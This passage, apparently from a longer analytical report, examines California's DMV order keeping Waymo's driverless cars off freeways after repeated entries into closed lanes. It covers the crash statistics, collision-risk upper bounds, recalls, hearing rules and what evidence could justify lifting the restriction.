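The fault would appear in crash statistics only after a car had hit something. All 13 incursions in April and May happened within the period Waymo's data cover, but none added to its crash totals. If the 271.3 million miles include freeways, the distance those cars drove inside the closures counts as crash-free driving.

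If one of the cars had killed a road worker in May, Waymo's crash statistics would barely have changed. Its total of serious crashes would have risen from about three to four, and its cars would still have had about 93% fewer than human drivers, instead of 95%. Waymo could therefore keep an excellent overall record while its cars repeatedly endangered the same small group of people.

Waymo has also treated dangerous behaviour as a safety defect before anyone was hurt. In December 2025 it decided to recall its software because cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions. Its Safety Board also considered how often human drivers make the same mistake.

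Human drivers also enter construction closures, and Waymo's cars might do so less often for each closure they pass. That would be a much better defence than the company's general crash rate, but showing it would require knowing how many closures each group passed.

### What the absence of collisions can show

Waymo can point out that none of the known incursions caused a collision. A short calculation shows how much reassurance that provides.

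Suppose that every incursion has the same chance, *p*, of causing a collision, that the incursions are independent, and that the record includes all of them. The chance of *n* incursions without a collision is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest value of *p* that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

There were at least 16 incursions without a collision: six in Phoenix in April, seven in the Bay Area in May, and three near Burlingame in November. That puts the upper limit on the collision rate at about 17%, or roughly one collision in six incursions.

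The number of incursions may be higher. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that a new recall in November followed 11 entries into closed freeway lanes. Some of these incursions may already have been known. If the 11 include the three near Burlingame but none from the spring, the total is 24.

| What counts as one observation | Number without a collision | Upper limit on the chance of a collision |
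|---|---|---|
| Each day with incursions, for the 16 with known dates | 4 | 53% |
| Each Bay Area incursion in May and November | 10 | 26% |
| Each incursion with a known date | 16 | 17% |
| The same, plus eight more if none of Hale's 11 date from the spring | 24 | 12% |

The first row matters because the incursions were probably not independent. Fifteen of the 16 happened on three days. If several cars passed through the same site on the same night, the workers and machinery may have been in much the same places each time, so the later cars provided little new evidence. But counting each day as one observation probably goes too far, since each car could still have hit somebody. A fair limit for the 16 incursions is between 17% and 53%.

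These figures are upper limits. The true chance of a collision could be 1% or lower, and a collision would not necessarily cause a severe injury. The calculation shows only that the lack of collisions is not enough to determine how dangerous an incursion is.

The chance that an incursion causes a collision matters because the DMV's legal standard depends on what might happen before an investigation ends. Waymo's cars had at least three incursions in the 99 days after it began restoring freeway rides. At that rate, a two-month investigation would see about two more. If each had a 17% chance of causing a collision, the chance of at least one collision would be about 31%, which would worry most people. If each had a 1% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 2%, and an "imminent hazard" finding would be hard to defend.

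The cars' speeds and their distance from workers would be better evidence than either the 271 million miles or the lack of collisions.

### Whether old miles describe current software

Bryan Reimer, the MIT researcher who commented on the order to Sataua, raised a different problem with Waymo's statistics. The company keeps changing its cars and software, so data from several years ago may not reflect how its cars drive now.

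Waymo has a reasonable argument for combining data from all its software versions. Splitting the data into small periods would make the results less certain, and safety researchers often group versions of a technology in the same way. Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles by the end of 2024, so more than 80% of the 271.3 million miles came in the following 18 months, and old software can't explain much of the overall result.

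Reimer's point is much stronger for freeway closures. Waymo finished installing its revised construction-zone software on 29 June, one day before its crash data end. The record therefore contains almost no driving with the software that was supposed to prevent the November incursions, and the older miles cannot show whether that correction worked.

Waymo decides whether each new version is safe before releasing it, using simulations, tests and a safety case. It uses crash statistics later to check that process, and does not claim that they prove each version is safe. For freeway closures, the events of 5 November were another check, and they suggest that Waymo approved the revised software too soon.

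Reimer also thinks matching human drivers is only a starting point. If Waymo is going to expand, he said, "it's gotta be magnitudes safer". By the company's figures, its cars have about one twentieth as many serious crashes as human drivers, but a little over one sixth as many injury crashes. Reimer was describing what it would take to win public acceptance, which is a different standard from the DMV's.

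### Was the order proportionate?

The best argument against the order is that it may lead people to travel in more dangerous ways. Passengers who can no longer take a Waymo on the freeway may drive themselves, take a taxi with a human driver, or stay with Waymo but spend longer on city streets, where there are more opportunities for a crash.

The second effect is probably small for each trip. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 100,000 trips of 15 miles on city streets would produce about one injury crash. The increase would be smaller than that, because the same trips by freeway would also carry some crash risk. But the total harm from the order depends on how many freeway trips it prevents and how many passengers switch to human drivers, and Waymo's safety statistics include neither number.

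The risk also falls on different people. Passengers choose to ride in a Waymo and benefit from the trip, while road workers in a closure do neither and depend on drivers to respect the cones. A lower average risk for everyone else does little to justify a higher risk for those workers.

Before the order, safety groups and unions disagreed about what evidence should count. In July, Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road-safety offices, warned against overreacting to "a single viral video" or an isolated incident. He wanted regulators to use consistent data from millions of miles, according to Smart Cities Dive. The traffic break on Interstate 280 fits his warning quite well, but the incursions, on which the DMV based its finding, happened repeatedly.

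Labour leaders were much more critical of Waymo. In August, the union group Teamsters California sued the DMV over its new rules for driverless heavy trucks. Its co-chair, Peter Finn, said that "every day brings new evidence" of Waymo's cars putting the public at risk (Teamsters, 2026), and that much heavier trucks at highway speeds would be even more dangerous. The crash record contradicts his description of Waymo's service as a whole, but his concern about speed is more persuasive because both sets of crash statistics leave out freeways.

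The order's limited scope makes it easier to defend. Waymo's crash record is strongest on city streets and weakest on freeways, and the DMV stopped only the freeway service. A full suspension would have been much harder to reconcile with the evidence, unless the DMV could show that the same fault was also causing serious danger on city streets.

Waymo's own actions also support a halt of some kind. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that the company announced two more recalls within days of the order becoming public, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over manual traffic control. As with an earlier recall, Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem, and it was still developing a remedy, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

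After the November incursions, the DMV had good reason not to let Waymo decide again when its software was ready for freeways. Waymo had made that decision itself after a voluntary pause in May, and had returned to freeways in the summer. It could still argue that another voluntary pause would have been enough, since it stopped freeway rides in the other states without an order. Torchinsky, a motoring writer, considered stopping those rides the right decision.

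## What Waymo must show to return to California's freeways

The DMV must lift the restriction once Waymo satisfies the agency that it has fixed the problems behind the order. Waymo could also ask for a hearing on whether the DMV had grounds for the order. In early December the restriction was still in force, and Waymo was working on the remedy for a new federal recall over closed freeway lanes.

### The DMV's conditions

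The restriction will stay in place until Waymo "demonstrates to the Department" that it has taken effective corrective action, according to the DMV statement in KQED's report. Sataua reported that Waymo must show that its cars recognise construction zones and emergency vehicles and react to them safely, and that they do the same for "other roadway hazards".

The DMV has not published a deadline, a required number of test miles or a pass mark. It has not said publicly whether the cars must avoid every closure in a test or only do much better than before. According to Potter, the DMV has also given no timeline for its review.

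The first two items reflect the November incidents, but "other roadway hazards" is much broader and could include debris, stalled cars or a flooded lane. The DMV's rules tie lifting a restriction to "the deficiencies precipitating" it. If Waymo fixed how its cars respond to closures and patrol cars, and the DMV still kept Waymo off freeways over an unrelated hazard, Waymo could argue that the DMV was asking for more than the rules allow.

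Checking other hazards makes good engineering sense, though. Waymo told NHTSA in the June recall that its cars might have prioritized other freeway hazards over construction zones, and a repair could make the cars give those other hazards too little priority.

### Submitting evidence of a fix

Under section 228.22(d) of the California DMV's deployment rules, Waymo can ask the DMV to lift the restriction by submitting data describing how it has addressed the deficiencies. Once the DMV is satisfied, it "shall lift" the restriction. Section 228.24(c) imposes the same duty, so it should not matter which section the DMV used for the order.

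The rules set no deadline for the DMV to answer. By contrast, when a company applies for a permit, the DMV has 30 business days to tell it whether the application is incomplete. The hearing rules cover refusals to issue a permit and orders against an existing one, but they do not mention a refusal to lift a restriction. If the DMV found the evidence inadequate, Waymo would have to submit more or, presumably, go to court.

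The DMV could let Waymo back in stages, although it has not said it plans to. The order restricts two permits, and the DMV could restore driverless freeway testing before paid rides. It could also replace the ban with a milder restriction, such as a limit on the number of cars. Either step would produce evidence from real driverless trips while exposing fewer people to the risk.

Waymo does not appear to need a new application, because its approved permit already included freeways. To add a type of road, a company must apply to amend its permit, and must then provide an updated safety case and complete at least 25,000 test miles. The DMV could still use those requirements as a rough guide to how much evidence to expect from Waymo.

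### Asking for a hearing

Under section 228.26(b), a company that receives an immediate order has five days from receipt to request a hearing. The DMV must hold the hearing within a reasonable time, and no more than 21 days after the request. The order stays in force throughout this process.

If Waymo received the order on 11 November, the day it took effect, it had until 16 November to request a hearing, which was the day before the public learned of the order. The hearing would then have to take place by 7 December. These dates assume that the rule means calendar days, which is likely because other parts of the same rules specify "business days".

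There is no public sign that Waymo asked for a hearing, though it could have done so without announcing it. Waymo said in a statement that it was working "diligently and responsibly" with the DMV and other state officials to resume freeway driving, which suggests that it chose to submit evidence instead. If it did not request a hearing, section 228.22(d) is now its main way to return to the freeways.

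A hearing would have had clear disadvantages for Waymo. The DMV's director, or a DMV employee appointed by the director, would have run it. The only issue would have been whether there were legal grounds for acting against the permit, so Waymo could have won without fixing anything by showing that there were none. But a repair made after 11 November would not have settled whether there was an imminent hazard on that date.

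The rules on refused permits, which section 228.26 refers to, allow the DMV 30 days after a hearing to notify the company of its decision. If that period also applies to restrictions, Waymo might not have had an answer until 6 January 2027.

Waymo then made such a challenge harder to win by filing a federal recall over the same kind of behaviour. It would have had to argue that its freeway driving was not an imminent hazard while telling NHTSA that its cars had a safety defect on freeways. A safety defect need not be an imminent hazard, but the two positions would have been awkward to defend together.

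### The two recalls of 19 November

Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA on 19 November, eight days after the order took effect, and announced them the next day. Each covers 4,488 vehicles with the fifth or sixth generation of Waymo's driving system, apparently the entire fleet, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Only one concerns freeways, and Waymo had not finished a remedy for it.

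| | Closed freeway lanes | Manual traffic control |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | A car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it | A car may respond wrongly to directions from police or other emergency workers at an intersection |
| Incidents described | Eight from 1 October to 6 November, and three on 9 November | A collision after something temporarily obstructed the officer directing the car |
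| Remedy | Still in development on 30 November | Software update completed on 6 November |
| Protection until then | Waymo keeps the cars off freeways | Not needed |

None of the 11 closed-lane incidents happened in the spring, so adding them to the 13 incursions in April and May brings the known total to 24. It is unclear how many of the 11 happened in California.

The DMV says three cars entered the closure near Burlingame on 5 November, but Rivers reports that three cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. If these were separate events, the Burlingame cars are probably among the earlier eight, and three more cars entered closed lanes two days before the order, which would help explain why the DMV acted when it did. The two accounts could also describe the same event, with one of the dates wrong. The total is 24 in either case.

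The recall report describes the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) attributes that phrase to the DMV, but its link leads to the federal report. "Closed lanes" is broader than "freeway construction zones", the term in the June recall, because authorities also close lanes after crashes or to clear debris.

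Neither recall clearly covers the traffic break on Interstate 280. The manual-control recall is about intersections. The other is about closed lanes, and a traffic break may not close any. Even after completing both recalls, Waymo could still have to show the DMV that its cars will stay behind a line of patrol cars.

### What an open recall allows the DMV to do

Section 228.24(b)(5) lets the DMV immediately suspend, revoke or restrict a deployment permit if the company's cars are subject to an open NHTSA recall related to their driving system. A suspension on this ground can apply only to the recalled vehicles.

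That limit gives Waymo little protection, because the closed-lane recall appears to cover its whole fleet. The DMV could suspend the permit for all the affected cars without first finding an imminent hazard. That would stop the driverless taxi service on California's city streets as well. The manual-control recall would be a weaker basis for a suspension, because Waymo had updated the cars before it filed the recall.

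The DMV does not have to use this power, and it has not announced that it will. A suspension would do little more to protect road workers, because the closed-lane fault occurs on freeways, where the November order already bars the driverless cars.

But Waymo will probably have to finish the federal recall remedy before it can return, although the DMV has not made this an explicit condition. If the DMV lifted the restriction before the remedy was ready, it would be readmitting cars with an acknowledged, unrepaired freeway defect.

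The federal process may also give the public its first detailed account of the new fix. When Waymo recalled its cars over flooded roads in May, it had only an interim remedy of tighter weather limits and updated maps. In its letter acknowledging that recall, NHTSA (2026) required Waymo to file an amended report describing the remedy. The agency is likely to require the same for closed freeway lanes.

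Completing the recall will not prove that the fix works. Waymo finished installing the June remedy within the month, and its cars were entering closed lanes again by October.

### Why another fix is harder to prove

Waymo has now made three sets of corrections, and its cars have entered closed freeway lanes after each of them.

| Correction in 2026 | What Waymo changed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
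| After the Phoenix incursions in April | How it learned of freeway closures and responded to them | Seven cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on 18 May |
| The June recall | Recognition of construction zones, priorities, speed, response to emergency vehicles, and remote help | Eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November |
| Update on 6 November | Measures to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" | Three cars entered lanes that crews had closed with cones |

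The last row comes from the recall report, which Wilkins quotes. The wording suggests the update was meant to keep cars away from closures rather than help them recognise closures, but Waymo has not explained it publicly.

The June remedy already addressed most of what the DMV now wants Waymo to demonstrate, so another list of software improvements, even sensible ones, would be weak evidence. The DMV needs results showing what the cars do when they reach a closure, and an explanation of why Waymo's earlier tests did not predict the failures.

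Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, but the incidents in the recall start on 1 October. The June software may have worked until a later version weakened it. Alternatively, there may have been too few freeway trips over the summer to reveal the problem, or a new type of closure may have caused it. If a later version was responsible, Waymo would have to show both that the current version works and that it rechecks old failures before each release.

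The new fix must also work on more than one driving system. The June recall covered only cars with the fifth-generation system, while the November recall includes the sixth. If the two generations differ in sensors or software, good results from one would not necessarily apply to the other.

Waymo has had a similar problem with school buses. In mid-November, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether an earlier recall had stopped nearly 3,000 of its cars from passing buses with flashing red lights. Claims Journal reported that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix. The school bus and freeway faults may be unrelated, but the inquiry gives regulators another reason not to assume that an update works because Waymo has installed it.

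### Evidence that could satisfy the DMV

The DMV has not said what evidence it would accept. The options below are inferences from the department's rules and from how the earlier corrections failed.

| Evidence | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Whether the new software avoids the 24 known incursions and thousands of variations on them | Engineers may leave out the situation that causes the next failure |
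| Closed-course trials | Whether real cars respond correctly to cones, signs and patrol cars | Waymo can stage only a limited number of layouts |
| Freeway driving with a specialist at the wheel | How the system handles real closures in normal traffic | The specialist may take over before the system's mistake is clear |
| Live closure data | Whether Waymo knows about closures in time, and how many its cars have passed | Notices can be late, incomplete or wrong |

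Simulation is the obvious place to start because Waymo presumably has sensor recordings from the cars that went wrong. It can run the new software on those recordings, then vary the spacing of the cones, the lighting or the surrounding traffic. Software that passes every known case can still fail on a new one, so the DMV would learn more if it or an outside expert chose some test cases that Waymo's engineers had not seen.

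A closed course is especially suitable for testing how Waymo's car responds to traffic breaks, because real ones are hard to find on demand and a mistake near one could endanger officers. Waymo could have drivers in patrol cars weave across several lanes, with and without flashing lights, and check that its car stays behind them. CHP officers could help make the exercise realistic.

Supervised freeway driving, which Waymo says it is still doing, provides the most realistic evidence available while the order lasts. A count of actual incursions into closures would be misleading, because a good supervising specialist will prevent them. Waymo would also have to report every time the specialist took over near a closure, and use simulation to estimate what the car would have done without the takeover.

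The number and variety of closures that Waymo's cars pass would be more informative than their mileage, which is weak evidence on its own. A hundred cars driving 250 miles each would cover 25,000 miles in a day, but they might all pass the same few closures. Records from road authorities could help Waymo count the closures.

The calculation that puts an upper limit on the chance of a collision also works for closures. If each closure is an independent and fair test, it gives the number that the cars must pass without an entry to rule out a given entry rate with 95% confidence:

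| Entry rate that Waymo wants to rule out | Closures its cars must pass without an entry |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Even the strictest of these rates might be too lenient for a large fleet. At an entry rate of one in 10,000, a fleet that passed 1,000 closures a day would still enter one about every ten days. The DMV would have to decide what rate it could accept, and consider how fast the cars go after entering and how soon they stop.

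In addition to these tests, Waymo could promise to act after a failure, for instance by taking all its driverless cars off a stretch of freeway as soon as one enters a closure there. That would not prevent the first incursion, but it might have prevented several of the seven on 18 May if those cars arrived one after another.

### The position in early December

California's restriction remained in force in early December, and the DMV had not announced a date for reviewing it. Waymo's driverless taxis were still running on city streets. On 30 November, the latest report on the closed-lane recall still described the remedy as unfinished. Any hearing Waymo had requested could still have been pending.

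Waymo took 71 days after its May restriction to resume freeway rides for paying passengers, which is a rough guide to how long a return might take this time. The same interval from 11 November would end on 21 January 2027. That date is not a forecast, because Waymo now has to persuade the DMV as well as itself, and it has to improve on its last repair.

Waymo's freeway rides also remained paused in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The November recall covers its cars there too, and Waymo is keeping them off freeways as an interim protection against the defect. Once it has a remedy, it could return to those freeways before California's. Driverless trips there would give the DMV evidence that supervised tests cannot provide, though another incursion would be a reason to keep California's restriction.
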